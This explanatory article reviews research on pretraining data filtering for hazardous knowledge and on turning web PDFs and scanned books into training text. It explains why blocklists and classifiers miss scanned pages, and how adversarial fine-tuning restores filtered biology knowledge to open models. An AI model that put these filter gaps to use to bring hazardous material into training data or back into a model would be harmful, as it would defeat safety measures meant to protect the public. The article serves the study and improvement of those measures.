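# Text stored as images in AI training data, and the text filters that cannot read it

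## What text filters read, and how text comes to be stored as pixels

A large language model picks up most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first and largest stage of its training, in which it learns by predicting a vast body of data. Most of that data is text from the web, and some of the text covers subjects that a developer would rather keep out of the model, such as ways to make a virus more dangerous. One remedy is to run a text filter before training starts. This is a program that reads the text of each training document and removes those on an unwanted subject. The filter works only on characters, but a good deal of the world's writing is stored in computer files as pictures, such as scanned book pages, photographs of whiteboards and slides saved as images. A text filter cannot read these until someone converts them back into characters.

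### One page in three files

Suppose a page in a beekeeping handbook contains the sentence "Fit the queen excluder before the main honey flow, and scrape the propolis off the frames." A queen excluder is a grille that keeps the queen out of the honey store, and propolis is the resin bees use as glue. A developer who wants a model that knows nothing about beekeeping writes a blocklist, a list of terms whose presence marks a document for removal or closer checking. This blocklist has two entries, "queen excluder" and "propolis", and the rule is to remove any page that contains both.

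If the page is on a website, the sentence sits in an HTML file as ordinary characters between formatting tags. A short program strips the tags and searches the remaining text. Both terms match, so the filter removes the page.

If the page is a PDF exported from a word processor, an extraction program has to pull out the text before the search can run. A PDF is mostly a set of instructions for putting marks on paper, but a file made this way also has a text layer, the machine-readable characters stored inside the PDF. A line break may have split "propolis" into "propo-" and "lis", and the search will miss it unless another step rejoins hyphenated words. With that repair, both terms match again.

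Suppose somebody scans the printed page. At 300 dots per inch, an A4 page becomes about 8.7 million pixels, each stored as a brightness or colour value. The file may be a PDF and may look the same on screen as the exported one, but it contains no characters. The extraction program returns an empty string, and the blocklist search finds zero terms in it, just as it would on a page about tax law. Unless somebody wrote a rule for empty strings, the log will list the scan among the pages that passed.

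Trying to select a word with the cursor usually shows whether a PDF contains text or only images of text. A PDF with selectable text may still have begun as paper, because some scanning software adds a text layer using optical character recognition (OCR), which converts a picture of text into characters. Anyone who builds a training set from web PDFs therefore has to separate the files that need OCR from those that do not.

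### What becomes of a page that exists only as pixels

The builder of a training set can convert the scanned page to text, leave it out, or train on the picture.

Once an OCR program converts the page to text, the beekeeping blocklist works on it as it would on a web page, except where OCR errors misspell a term (a search for "propolis" will not match "propo1is"). If a developer filters before running OCR, the filter checks an empty string and the model is then trained on the full page.

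A pipeline built for text leaves out scanned pages by default. It extracts an empty string from the page, a minimum-length rule discards it, and the model never receives the words. This is harmless from a safety standpoint, though the model also loses whatever was useful in the scans. The exclusion may not last, because the file is still on the web and a cheaper OCR program next year could bring the pages that this year's pipeline discarded into a training set.

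The remaining possibility is to train on the page as an image. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with its own number. A model that also accepts pictures has a vision encoder, which turns patches of an image into vectors of numbers. Each vector the language model receives is called a visual token. A page image of 1,008 by 1,400 pixels, cut into squares 28 pixels wide with one visual token for each, gives 36 × 50 = 1,800 visual tokens. (Real models differ in patch size, and some merge neighbouring patches.) The string "propolis" never appears in this process, so a blocklist has nothing to match. The image still contains the shapes of the letters, which a model may or may not learn to use.

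The picture usually comes with a caption, a transcript, or the surrounding paragraphs from a web page, and the model is trained to predict that text with the picture as context. A developer can filter the accompanying text. This will remove the beekeeping page if the text is a full transcript, but not if it is only a caption that reads "from my grandfather's notebook".

Pages that were never scanned can also be stored as images. Anyone can render a PDF with a good text layer into page images, and a developer who deletes the extracted text but keeps the images has removed only one of the two copies of the page.

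### A working filter, step by step

The fullest public account of a text filter is in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between the non-profit research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. The researchers were concerned with open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. They wanted to know whether it would be hard to teach a dangerous subject to a model that had never read about it. As a stand-in for such a subject, they used the knowledge tested by WMDP-Bio, a set of about 1,270 multiple-choice questions that specialists wrote about biology related to biological weapons but harmless in itself.

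The filter has two stages, a blocklist and a classifier. The ICLR conference version of the paper, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026), describes how the team made the blocklist. They started with 15,231 scientific papers that experts had labelled as containing the stand-in knowledge. They prompted Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta, to pick out the scientific keywords in each paper that seldom appear in general writing, then to confirm that each keyword, taken alone, was relevant to biological risk. To remove terms common throughout biology, they kept only those with at least 40 per cent of their occurrences in the labelled papers. That left 6,178 terms. Some are highly specific ("canarypox virus", "firefly luciferase"), while others would turn up in many innocent documents ("bioinformatics", "inactivated vaccine").

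The blocklist stage counts how many of 6,178 terms appear in each document. Documents with fewer than two, which make up 91.58 per cent of the pretraining documents, stay in the training set without further review. The rest go to the classifier. The blocklist stage costs almost nothing to run, because looking up strings needs only ordinary processors.

The classifier is ModernBERT-Large, a small model that the team trained further on 198,184 labelled documents to estimate how likely a text is to contain the stand-in knowledge. This stage is meant to make distinctions that a keyword count cannot, such as between a paper on altering a virus and a leaflet about covering one's cough. Expert labels existed only for scientific papers, so to cover other kinds of web text the researchers had another model rewrite the papers as lectures, exams and magazine articles, and added some 75,000 web documents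 that Llama had labelled. The classifier scores a long document in chunks, and the filter removes the whole document if any chunk scores above 0.0105, a strict cut-off equal to an estimated likelihood of roughly one per cent.

Running both stages over everything added about 0.83 per cent to the computation used in training and took a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips. On labelled test documents, the blocklist caught 98 per cent of those it should have caught. But when the test set included web documents, fewer than half of the documents it flagged should have been flagged, which is why a second stage is worth having. The 98 per cent figure covers only text documents, so a scanned paper on the same subject would count as neither a catch nor a miss.

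The team then trained models of 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) from scratch. Each trained on 550 billion tokens: 500 billion from DCLM, a collection of English web pages, and then 50 billion in an "annealing" phase with more encyclopaedia articles, academic papers and question-and-answer material. One model trained on unfiltered data. For the "Strong Filter" model, the researchers used only the blocklist in both phases and removed every document with two matches, which came to 8.42 per cent of the pretraining documents and 9.36 per cent of the annealing documents. The "Weak Filter" model differed only in annealing, where the researchers used both the blocklist and the classifier. They kept flagged documents that the classifier had cleared, and removed 4.96 per cent.

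| Model | WMDP-Bio, multiple choice | WMDP-Bio, answer completion | General knowledge, average of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 42.97% | 36.34% | 56.05% |
| Strong Filter | 35.37% | 24.44% | 55.53% |
| Weak Filter | 33.99% | 26.77% | 57.88% |

Guessing at random gives 25 per cent on both versions of the biology test. The multiple-choice version turned out to be easy to game. Choosing the longest answer every time scores 46 per cent, and three other language models answered 405 of the questions correctly without being shown the question. The researchers dropped those 405, so the multiple-choice column covers only 868 questions. In the completion version, the model never gets the four options side by side. The researchers measure the probability it gives each answer separately and count the most probable as its choice. The filtered models score at about chance on this version.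 On multiple choice they stay nine or ten points above chance, and it is hard to say how much of that comes from remaining biology knowledge and how much from skill at exams. Their general knowledge scores barely changed, although the blocklist had removed some 34 million documents, many of them harmless. In EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* post, the researchers say this pushed them towards thinking that filtering too little is a more common problem than filtering too much.

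### Getting the knowledge back in

Low scores at release prove little about an open model, because anyone who downloads it can train it further. The researchers therefore attacked their own models with adversarial fine-tuning, which is further training on text about the subject they had tried to keep out. They trained on the WMDP papers, which include the sources of the test questions, in two passes totaling 305 million tokens and about 10,000 steps. Every model improved, but the filtered ones finished noticeably below the unfiltered baseline. Circuit breaking, the rival safeguard, trains a finished model to scramble its own internal signals when a forbidden subject comes up. It failed after a small amount of the same fine-tuning, and even after further training on Wikipedia text unrelated to biology. The Wikipedia training did not change the filtered models' biology scores.

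Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained models on protein sequences, strings of letters that stand for amino acids, and left out the proteins of viruses. The filtered models' gap on viral proteins grew with model size, but further training on the missing sequences closed it, for an estimated 47 to 79 dollars of rented computing at the largest size they tried. O'Brien and colleagues do not dispute that the computing is cheap. They argue that good data is the real obstacle, and they point out that making the WMDP datasets and tests cost over 200,000 dollars. The disagreement depends on how easily an attacker can get the missing material, and Maiwald and colleagues looked at a case where it is easy.

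Filtering has another limit, which doesn't depend on an attacker training the model further. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 biology questions from the abstracts of WMDP papers, then asked their models each question with and without the abstract in the prompt. Without the abstract, the filtered models scored near chance. With it, they did almost as well as the unfiltered model, because they could still read a passage and draw an answer from it. A text filter on training data therefore doesn't stop a model from getting facts through the prompt. This experiment could not test whether models also get them from page images in the training data.

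O'Brien and colleagues also suspect that filtering suits precise knowledge, which a model can get only from a small share of documents, but not general tendencies such as rudeness. Other teams had filtered out toxic writing and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly concludes that filtering seems to limit harmful capabilities better when developers apply it to broad domains of knowledge than to narrow behaviours, and that at scale it runs into high costs and filtering errors. If O'Brien and colleagues are right, knowledge found in few documents is easy to remove when the filter catches all of them, but any scanned documents it misses matter more.

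### Finer filters

In the same month, Anthropic reported its own experiment in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), which compared six ways of detecting information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The method that needed the least compute matched the names of dangerous things and measured how densely they occur. The one that needed the most prompted a large model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a written description of what to flag. The large model scored best on test documents but needed far too much compute to run over a whole training set, so the team scanned the data with a much smaller model that they had trained on labelled examples.

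Chen and colleagues trained models from scratch with and without the filter, on equal numbers of documents. Accuracy on WMDP questions was 33.7 per cent without the filter and 30.8 per cent with it. They describe this as a 33 per cent reduction because they count only the score above the 25 per cent expected from guessing, which fell from 8.7 points to 5.8. Scores on tests of prose, code and general knowledge did not drop significantly. The effect on WMDP accuracy is modest, as the models scored little above chance even without the filter and kept two thirds of that margin with it.

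Chen and colleagues also tried adding the large model as a second check on whatever the small one had flagged. This should have improved the filter, but the model trained on the filtered data ended up with slightly more knowledge of the weapons material than one trained with no filter. They suggest that their test documents, which language models had written, were not enough like real training documents. This failure may matter more for scanned text than their headline number, because OCR output from an old scan is even less like clean model-written prose. A good score on such prose is therefore weak evidence that a filter will work on scans.

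All these filters keep or remove whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, instead filtered single tokens, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. A small classifier uses the words on both sides of each token to mark it as medical or not, since a word like "virus" may belong to medicine or to computing. Training then either keeps the medical tokens as context but ignores the model's predictions of them, or replaces them with a blank marker. The models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, replacing the tokens left the model as poor at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. With document filtering, the figure was about one thirtieth. The gap between the two methods widened as models grew.

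An example that Rathi and Radford cite explains why the difference is so large. GPT-2, an early language model, was trained on English pages but could manage some basic French, because those pages contained scattered French phrases. Similarly, a document filter will keep a cookery article that has two sentences of medicine in it. A folder of unfiltered scans might therefore matter even if it made up a tiny part of the training data, provided that models learn from text in images nearly as well as from ordinary text. However, Rathi and Radford also found that an inaccurate classifier can still make an effective filter if developers set it to remove more and use enough computation for pretraining. A stricter setting can catch tokens the classifier misjudges, but not tokens it never receives.

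Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, again used medicine as the stand-in. They ranked the documents of a web corpus by medical content and removed the top 20 per cent of tokens. Then, every 50 steps of ordinary training, they inserted one step that made the model worse at predicting the most medical of the removed documents. At about one billion parameters, an attacker needed 2.09 million tokens of medical papers to bring the model level with an unfiltered one on medical text, against 0.10 million after filtering alone. The larger figure is about 20 times the smaller, but only 0.010 per cent of what the model had trained on.

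Their discussion of mistakes also applies to pages stored as images. A medical document that the classifier misses stays in the ordinary training data and is also missing from the set that the researchers use to suppress medical knowledge. The method can then counteract that document only to the extent that the suppression spreads to documents outside the set. If such a training set included images, a scanned page that no one had converted to text would be in the same position.

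None of these experiments used images. O'Brien and colleagues describe their models as "unimodal", here meaning text only, and list multimodal models, which also take in images, as future work. Rathi and Radford, and later Glarou and Jaggi, trained on FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web text. Chen and colleagues describe text classifiers and text tests and do not mention images. The protein models trained only on strings of letters. The scores, the attack budgets and the 7,000-fold slowdown therefore all apply to models whose every training document could pass through the filter as characters. A developer who filters the text the same way but also trains on a billion page images cannot assume those numbers apply. Getting comparable numbers would require training such a model twice, with and without the page images on the filtered subject, and testing both versions on that subject with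 text-only questions.

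## FinePDFs: turning 1.3 billion web PDFs into text

*FinePDFs* (2025) is the largest public set of training text made only from PDFs, with about 3 trillion tokens from 475 million documents in 1,733 languages. Hynek Kydlíček, Guilherme Penedo and Leandro von Werra, researchers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, took the files from Common Crawl, a free archive of the web that supplies most open training sets. They used 105 snapshots from summer 2013 to February 2025. Builders of earlier training sets had used the HTML in those snapshots and mostly skipped the PDFs, which cost far more to process, so much of the text in FinePDFs had been on the web for years without reaching open training data.

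The date on the team's write-up, 6 January 2025, is a year too early, since the text discusses OCR tests from May 2025 and cites the December 2025 report on the language model Olmo 3. *HuggingFace echoes SafeDocs with new PDF datasets* (2026), a notice from the PDF Association, the format's industry body, gives the date as 6 January 2026, which fits those references. Hugging Face had already released the first version of the dataset on 7 September 2025 and a version with quality scores on 11 November.

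### Fetching the files again

Common Crawl keeps only the start of a large file. Until March 2025 it cut files off at 1 megabyte, and the limit is now 5 megabytes. Few HTML pages are larger than 1 megabyte, but PDFs often are because they contain fonts and pictures. In one snapshot from 2023, Common Crawl had cut short 25.6 per cent of the PDFs and about 2 per cent of the HTML files.

Programs can recover little text from a PDF that has been cut short, because the index that locates its pages is usually at the end of the file. In *Counting Documents Is Not Counting Text*, Foppiano (2026) cut about 1.2 million whole PDFs down to 1 megabyte each and ran two common extraction programs on them. The first program recovered 11.4 per cent of the text and the second 1.4 per cent. The first opened almost every file and reported a page count, but returned no text for 72 per cent of the files. A pipeline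 that only counts the files it can open would record these as successes, just as it would a scan.

The Hugging Face team downloaded the truncated files again from their original addresses. Of 303 million addresses, 162 million still returned something, and 137 million of those returned a PDF. Older snapshots had more dead links. The downloaded PDFs totaled 826 terabytes, or about 6 megabytes each. The team added the 1.33 billion files that Common Crawl had stored whole, then dropped identical copies and corrupted files, which left 1.29 billion PDFs.

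Another group had already done this on a smaller scale. The SafeDocs corpus holds nearly 8 million PDFs from a single 2021 snapshot. According to Digital Corpora, which hosts it, the builders took about 6 million directly from Common Crawl and downloaded nearly 2 million truncated ones again. The PDF Association objects that Hugging Face did not credit SafeDocs for the method, and adds that a 2020 SafeDocs paper led Common Crawl to raise its limit. Foppiano's study, which used the SafeDocs files for the measurements above, also offers an outside check on some of the FinePDFs figures.

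### The cheap route and the GPU route

In the team's early checks, the best text came from OCR with a vision-language model, which takes a picture of the page and writes out the words. Running one over all 1.29 billion files would have needed far more graphics chips (GPUs) than the team could afford, so they decided to send only scans to OCR and to read everything else from the text layer on ordinary processors.

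To sort the files, people first labelled 1,620 PDFs by hand according to whether their text could be extracted. The team then trained a classifier with XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. The classifier uses 127 measurements of each PDF, 7 about the whole file and 120 about eight randomly chosen pages. On labelled files held back from training, it reached an F1 score of 0.71, while the detector in MinerU, an existing extraction tool, scored 0.67. F1 combines the share of flagged files that really need OCR with the share of files needing OCR that the classifier flags, and a perfect score is 1. The held-back files, a fifth of the labelled set, can have included only about 30 to 45 that needed OCR, so the 0.04 gap might be due to chance. The team then set the classifier's threshold to miss as few scans as the GPU budget allowed.

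The classifier ran only on files that Common Crawl had stored in full. Hugging Face sent every re-fetched file to OCR without checking whether it had a text layer.

For PDFs with a readable text layer, the team used Docling, an open-source extraction library. It had run seven extractors over the same documents, trained a small language model on the output of each, and found that the model trained on Docling's output did best. Docling is slow for a program that doesn't use a GPU. It took 2.5 seconds a page before the team compressed its layout model and 1.4 seconds afterwards, while the fastest extractors took less than a hundredth of a second. The layout model finds the paragraphs, headings and tables on the page, and Docling fills them with characters from the text layer. Because no step recognises letters in pixels, Docling misses the words in a screenshot pasted into a Word document and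 exported as a PDF, even though the file as a whole counts as readable.

The GPU route used RolmOCR, a model from Reducto AI. Fireworks AI's *Rolm OCR* page describes it as a retrained version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open vision-language model. The pipeline turned each page into an image at least 1,280 pixels along its longer side, using at most 2,048 visual tokens, and RolmOCR transcribed it. The image and transcript together were limited to about 8,000 tokens. Sometimes the model repeated a line until it reached the token limit. After the team added a check that stopped these loops, throughput on one Nvidia H100 chip rose from 4.1 to 5.17 pages per second. At that speed, one chip needs about 54 hours to process a million pages.

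### How many PDFs lack usable text

The team sent 368.8 million of the 1.29 billion files to OCR, about 29 per cent. The hand-labelled sample suggests that only about 13 per cent of the files are scans, less than half the share sent to OCR. In that sample, 144 of 1,388 complete files and 83 of 232 truncated files needed OCR. The 13 per cent estimate weights these two rates by the number of files in each group, because truncated files made up 14 per cent of the sample but only 10 per cent of the pool.

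| | Stored whole | Truncated, then re-fetched | All files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files in the pool | 1,156 million | 131 million | 1,287 million |
| Share needing OCR in the sample | 10.4% | 35.8% | 13.0% (weighted) |
| Files needing OCR at that rate | 120 million | 47 million | 167 million |
| Files sent to OCR | 238 million (20.6%) | 131 million (100%) | 369 million (28.6%) |

The team therefore sent some 202 million more files to OCR than necessary, judging by the sample. About 84 million were truncated files, which all went to OCR whatever they contained. The other 118 million were complete files that the classifier flagged because of its cautious threshold. At most about half of the complete files it flagged needed OCR. False alarms cost money but don't lose documents, since OCR can also read pages that have a text layer.

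If the labelled files were drawn at random from each group, sampling error alone would put the true value of the 13 per cent estimate between about 11 and 15 per cent. The larger doubt is whether they were drawn at random, because a team training a classifier has a reason to look for difficult files, and the write-up does not explain how this team chose its files. It is also unclear whether the people labelling the 232 truncated files saw the cut-off copies or the re-fetched ones.

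Foppiano independently reports that 8.1 per cent of the 7.9 million PDFs in SafeDocs yield no text when an extraction program runs without OCR. A figure lower than Hugging Face's is to be expected, because a scan with a stamped page number, or with a garbled text layer from old scanning software, contains some text but not usable text. Together, the two sources support a range of about 8 to 15 per cent, or roughly 100 to 190 million files in the FinePDFs pool. Some of those files contain only photographs or drawings, with no words.

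All of these figures count files, which vary widely in length. In SafeDocs, 3 per cent of the documents that have any text hold half of it. Truncated files are 23 per cent of documents but hold 63 per cent of the text, and scans are common among them. If the sample's two rates applied to text instead of files, with that 63 per cent split, about 26 per cent of the text in web PDFs would need OCR. That estimate is probably too high, because a scanned page takes up many more bytes than a typed one, so a scan can pass 1 megabyte with only a few pages of writing. Foppiano points out that Hugging Face reports its OCR rate only by file, but Foppiano did not measure the share by text either.

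The estimate also misses pictures of text inside otherwise readable files. A 60-page report with a text layer and three scanned appendix pages counts as one readable file.

### What goes missing

Of the 368.8 million files sent to RolmOCR, 318.2 million produced usable text, a loss of 13.7 per cent. The loss was just under 1 per cent for files sent to Docling. The team discarded pages on which RolmOCR reached its length limit, repeated itself or failed outright, so some of the surviving documents have pages missing. *RefinedGAW* (2026), a dataset of German academic web pages, reports a similar loss from a pipeline that sent every PDF to OCR. Failed extraction, together with a rule against texts of 300 characters or fewer, removed 14 per cent of its 15 million files. Not all of the lost files contained writing, since a PDF of holiday photographs, for example, should produce no text.

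Much of the text inside charts went too, even where it was stored as characters. Docling marks text that belongs to a picture, and the team found that most of it was axis labels and stray numbers, so they kept a piece of picture text only if letters made up more than 80 per cent of its characters. This removes a lot of rubbish, but also short instructions that contain quantities. For example, the rule would delete a box in a beekeeping flow chart that reads "Syrup 2:1, 5 litres per hive", because only 18 of its 28 characters are letters. The team tested several cut-offs and found little difference in the scores of models trained on the results, but those scores measure general ability and would hardly change if particular facts were lost.

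Tables caused a similar difficulty. Extraction often broke them, and models trained on text with every table removed did best. The team suspected this was because only two of its tests involved tables, so it repaired the broken tables and kept the rest.

RolmOCR also sometimes produced fluent prose for pages that were blank or held only graphics, always starting with "The". For one page with only decorative handwriting, it wrote three paragraphs about networks and the complexity of modern society. The team estimated that this happened on about 0.1 per cent of pages, which means at least 300,000 pages across the 318 million files that went through OCR. To remove them, the team had another vision-language model check the pages whose text started with "The", and dropped those that were blank or held only graphics.

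This check can catch only invented text that begins in the expected way. Poznanski, Borchardt and colleagues (2025) found in *olmOCR* that models given only a picture of the page tended to finish incomplete sentences, and to make up longer passages where the picture was unclear. RolmOCR also works from the picture alone. An invented half-sentence at the bottom of an otherwise correct page would pass the FinePDFs check.

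These errors are less of a problem for a text filter if it runs after OCR, because the filter and the model in training then receive the same characters. If OCR drops a paragraph, the filter cannot check it, but the model cannot learn it from that document either.

### From files to tokens

The remaining steps resemble those for web pages. A program removed headers, footers and watermarks by looking for lines that recur at the top or bottom of many pages. Another identified the language of each page and averaged the results over the document. This gave 583 million English documents. Removing exact copies left 364 million, and a spam filter reduced that to 313 million. MinHash, which finds near-copies by comparing short fingerprints of documents, reduced the set to 207 million English documents holding 1.19 trillion tokens. Spanish, German and French follow with between 165 and 217 billion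 tokens each, and the total for all languages is 2.92 trillion. Finally, the team replaced email and public IP addresses with dummy ones.

The team trained 1.67-billion-parameter models on different mixtures of text and found that adding some PDF text to web text gave better scores than web text alone. Hugging Face recommends keeping the PDF share below a quarter. Other developers have since used the corpus. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a model trained partly on its Italian documents, and *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) lists it as a pretraining source.

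### What the PDFs are about

PDFs make up only about 0.6 per cent of the files in Common Crawl, but they are long. The median document in FinePDFs has about 5,300 characters, roughly twice the median for comparable web corpora. At the 95th percentile, FinePDFs documents have about 68,000 characters, compared with 11,000 to 13,000 in those corpora.

The PDFs also lean towards technical and official writing. Many of the top English sources are storage services where anyone can host a file, such as Amazon's S3. Sources with a subject of their own include the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, American state legislatures, the preprint server arXiv, the American Physical Society and the journal publishers Copernicus and MDPI. In other languages, the leading sources include the European Union's law portal, Japanese ministries and Czech university repositories. The list is long and no single site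 dominates it. One of the higher entries is a horse-racing results site, with hundreds of thousands of records that the search for near-copies did not remove.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's high ranking shows that specialist material is common in FinePDFs. It is not evidence of dangerous content, because a regulator's public documents have presumably had some review before release. O'Brien and colleagues built their blocklist from scientific papers, which circulate mostly as PDFs.

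The OCR route brought in documents that an ordinary web pipeline could easily have missed. Hugging Face's examples include a 1975 ordinance from South West Africa (now Namibia), a technical manual for cinema equipment, and a monograph on carcinogens from the International Agency for Research on Cancer. All three went through RolmOCR, although some files on that route will have had good text layers because the classifier is so cautious.

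### What the filters judged

The team's filters remove junk and find good teaching material, as intended. The team wrote four scoring guides and had a large language model, Qwen3-235B, apply them to about 300,000 documents. The guides score how useful a text is for school-level teaching, how expert or academic the writing is, how closely it resembles instructions or answered questions, and how clean the extraction is. The team then trained small models to imitate the scores, which made it practical to score the whole English set.

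For the main corpus, Hugging Face used only the score for instructions, and only to remove the worst English documents. These were mostly files presented as free copies of books but containing little except search keywords. It did not filter the other languages this way. *FinePDFs-Edu*, a smaller Hugging Face set of more than 350 billion tokens, keeps roughly the top tenth of documents in each of 69 languages by the school-level score.

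None of the filters screened for hazardous subjects. Hugging Face also chose not to filter sexual content, because its inspection found little in PDFs. It didn't use toxicity classifiers either, because they tend to remove text in certain dialects or about certain groups. It warns that a significant number of documents could contain harmful content. The *FinePDFs* collection, which contains everything released with the corpus, includes dozens of classifiers for educational value, one for instruction quality and one for OCR quality, but none for chemical, biological or nuclear material.

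Filtering by the school-level score may remove some hazardous text by accident, since the score is highest for writing without complex content. Selecting documents by the expert-writing score would be more likely to increase the share of hazardous text. The corpus has included both scores since November 2025.

Adding a hazard score would not have needed new tools, because the small English model was ModernBERT-large, which O'Brien and colleagues also used for their classifier. But the way the team used the model would not be safe for hazard scoring. It scored only the first 2,048 tokens of a document, plus the last 2,048 if the document was longer than 10,000 characters. That is enough to spot a fake book, but it would miss a dangerous chapter in the middle of a 300-page report. The gap is serious because documents of more than 50 pages hold over half of all the text in SafeDocs, according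 to Foppiano. O'Brien and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring long documents chunk by chunk.

### olmOCR and the PDFs in Olmo 3

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, reached a similar scale with a different design. Its olmOCR model has 7 billion parameters and was trained on about 260,000 pages that OpenAI's GPT-4o had transcribed. If a PDF has a text layer, olmOCR receives some of that text, with its position on the page, alongside the picture. Poznanski and colleagues found that this greatly reduced invented text, but a scan has no text layer, so the model must rely on the picture. They put the cost at 190 dollars per million pages, against 6,240 dollars for GPT-4o at its bulk price. When a page fails repeatedly, the program falls back on plain extraction, which gets no text from a scanned page.

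Poznanski and colleagues also classified 707 sample pages from their crawl of web PDFs. About 60 per cent were academic, 11 per cent legal and 2 per cent slideshows. The academic share is high partly because the crawler started from academic sites.

The laboratory trained its language model Olmo 3 on the output. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a crawl of 238 million PDFs, of which 160 million survived the early filters and extraction. After further filtering and selection, the remaining documents supplied 805 billion tokens, or 13.6 per cent of the pretraining mix. Unlike Hugging Face, the team ran OCR on all the documents that reached the extraction stage, whether or not they had a text layer. This gives olmOCR a chance to read words in a chart or pasted screenshot that Docling would miss. The team also dropped documents in which more than one page in 250 had needed the plain-text fallback, a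 much stricter rule than keeping a document with pages missing.

*Olmo 3* describes filtering these PDFs for language, spam, duplicates, personal information and quality, but again not for hazardous subjects. The team checked the language and counted spam keywords before OCR, and only for documents that already contained digital text. Scanned papers went to OCR without either check, so a hazard blocklist applied at that step would have missed them all.

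## Scanned books and journals: OCR errors and a filter built for them

"Vegetative electron microscopy" is a nonsense phrase that sounds like a laboratory technique. Scanning electron microscopy is a real technique, and biologists call a bacterium vegetative when it is growing rather than dormant as a spore. The combined phrase has appeared in about two dozen scientific papers, and several well-known language models will write it after a suitable prompt.

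A Russian chemist who uses a pseudonym spotted the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" in a 2022 paper on ibuprofen in waste water. Retraction Watch (2025), a news site about withdrawn research, reported that Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who looks for fraudulent papers, then found a possible source in a 1959 article printed in two columns. On one line, the left column has "vegetative", from a sentence about cell walls, and the right column has "electron microscopy". Software that reads straight across the page joins the two.

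Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, traced the phrase to two 1950s papers in *Bacteriological Reviews*. To test whether language models had learned it, they gave each model snippets of the original papers and checked whether it continued with the nonsense phrase or something sensible. The early models BERT and GPT-2 did not produce the phrase. GPT-3 produced it consistently, and for one prompt the 17 most likely continuations from GPT-3.5 all contained it. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 had also picked it up. After comparing what is known of the models' training sets, the researchers concluded that Common Crawl was the most likely source.

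That last step is an inference, and the phrase could also have reached the models through two Iranian papers from 2017 and 2019, both available before GPT-3 came out. They apparently used it because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot. The models completed prompts taken from the 1950s papers with the phrase, which favours the scans as the source, though a model trained on the phrase from another source might have done the same. The most likely explanation is still that the old pages reached the models as text, with the scanning error included.

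A keyword filter could remove the phrase from future training data, but as Snoswell and colleagues point out, it would also remove articles that explain the mistake, including their own. Publishers have also had trouble with the phrase. Springer Nature retracted the waste-water paper, while Elsevier first defended the wording in one of its journals as shorthand for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures" and later issued a correction.

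Every letter in the merged line was correct, so a spelling check would have found nothing wrong. Merged lines can also hide a term from a blocklist. If "queen" ends one line of the left column and "excluder" begins the next, a program that reads across the page puts text from the right column between them, and a search for "queen excluder" misses the term.

### Harvard's scanned library

Google began scanning Harvard Library's books in 2006. The Institutional Data Initiative, a group at the Harvard Law School Library, later retrieved the files from Google and turned them into a training set. *Institutional Books 1.0* (Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues, 2025) describes 983,004 public-domain volumes with 242 billion tokens, or about 246,000 tokens per volume. The group released the OCR text and catalogue data but shares the page images only with researchers and libraries, on request.

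The team detected 379 languages. English accounts for 44 per cent of the tokens, German for 17 and French for 14. About 60 per cent of the volumes date from 1820 to 1920, and the team could not date another third. The books' age limits the danger, since much of the vocabulary on O'Brien and colleagues' biology blocklist did not exist in 1890. Some danger remains because people have long written about explosives and poisons.

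The team trained a small model to assign each book to one of 20 Library of Congress subject classes. Language and literature was the largest, with 24 per cent of the collection, followed by law with 13 per cent. Science has about 120,000 volumes, medicine 35,000 and military science 7,500. The model used only catalogue data such as title, author and year, and it matched the existing classification on 97.8 per cent of 1,000 test records. A developer could use the same method to drop a whole class of books without relying on the OCR text, but the filter would be crude, since it would remove harmless books and keep a dangerous chapter in a general chemistry textbook.

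The team had two scores for the quality of the OCR. Google's own score averaged 88.4 out of 100, and the score from OCRoscope, a program by the Paris company PleIAs, averaged 88.2. OCRoscope runs a language detector on every run of seven words and counts how often the result matches the language of the whole document (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025, *Common Corpus*). Misread letters cause the detector to make mistakes on short passages, so a low score suggests bad OCR. On an extract from a French newspaper of 1793, OCRoscope gave 59 per cent, while the French National Library's estimate for the whole document was 85. Neither of the team's scores is the percentage of characters that the OCR got right, so a score of 88 can't be turned into an error rate. The Harvard scores also vary widely from book to book. A separate measure, of how compactly a text converts to tokens, picked out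 English volumes made up mainly of tables, graphs and sheet music, which the OCR had captured badly.

Cargnelutti and colleagues then cleaned up the layout of 860,000 volumes in the five most common languages. A small model predicted each line's type (part of a paragraph, a heading, a page number), and a program used the predictions to rejoin paragraphs and remove page numbers and running heads. The predictions matched a larger model's labels 71 per cent of the time, which the team considered good enough for a rough signal. The cleanup did not correct misread letters.

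Lowry-Duda, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional Books — Enriched Text*, also left individual OCR mistakes uncorrected in the follow-up version of August 2026, to stay close to the source. They did repair words that the printer had split at the end of a line. For each line-end hyphen, their program compared three readings: one joined word, a hyphenated word, or two words with a dash between them. It chose the most likely reading based on letter patterns in the language and in the book itself, and removed 2.3 billion hyphens.

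That came to 4.9 hyphens per English page. If a page has about 400 words, one word in 80 was split. The rate must be higher for long words, which include most technical terms. Lowry-Duda and colleagues also give an example of technical text on which their method does badly, and a blocklist misses any term that stays split.

Several language models have already been trained on the collection. It supplied 97.7 per cent of the 54 billion tokens used to train TypewriterLM, a model limited to English from before 1913, and part of the training text for talkie-1930, a similar model with a later cut-off. It was also a source of long documents for K2-V2, a general reasoning model.

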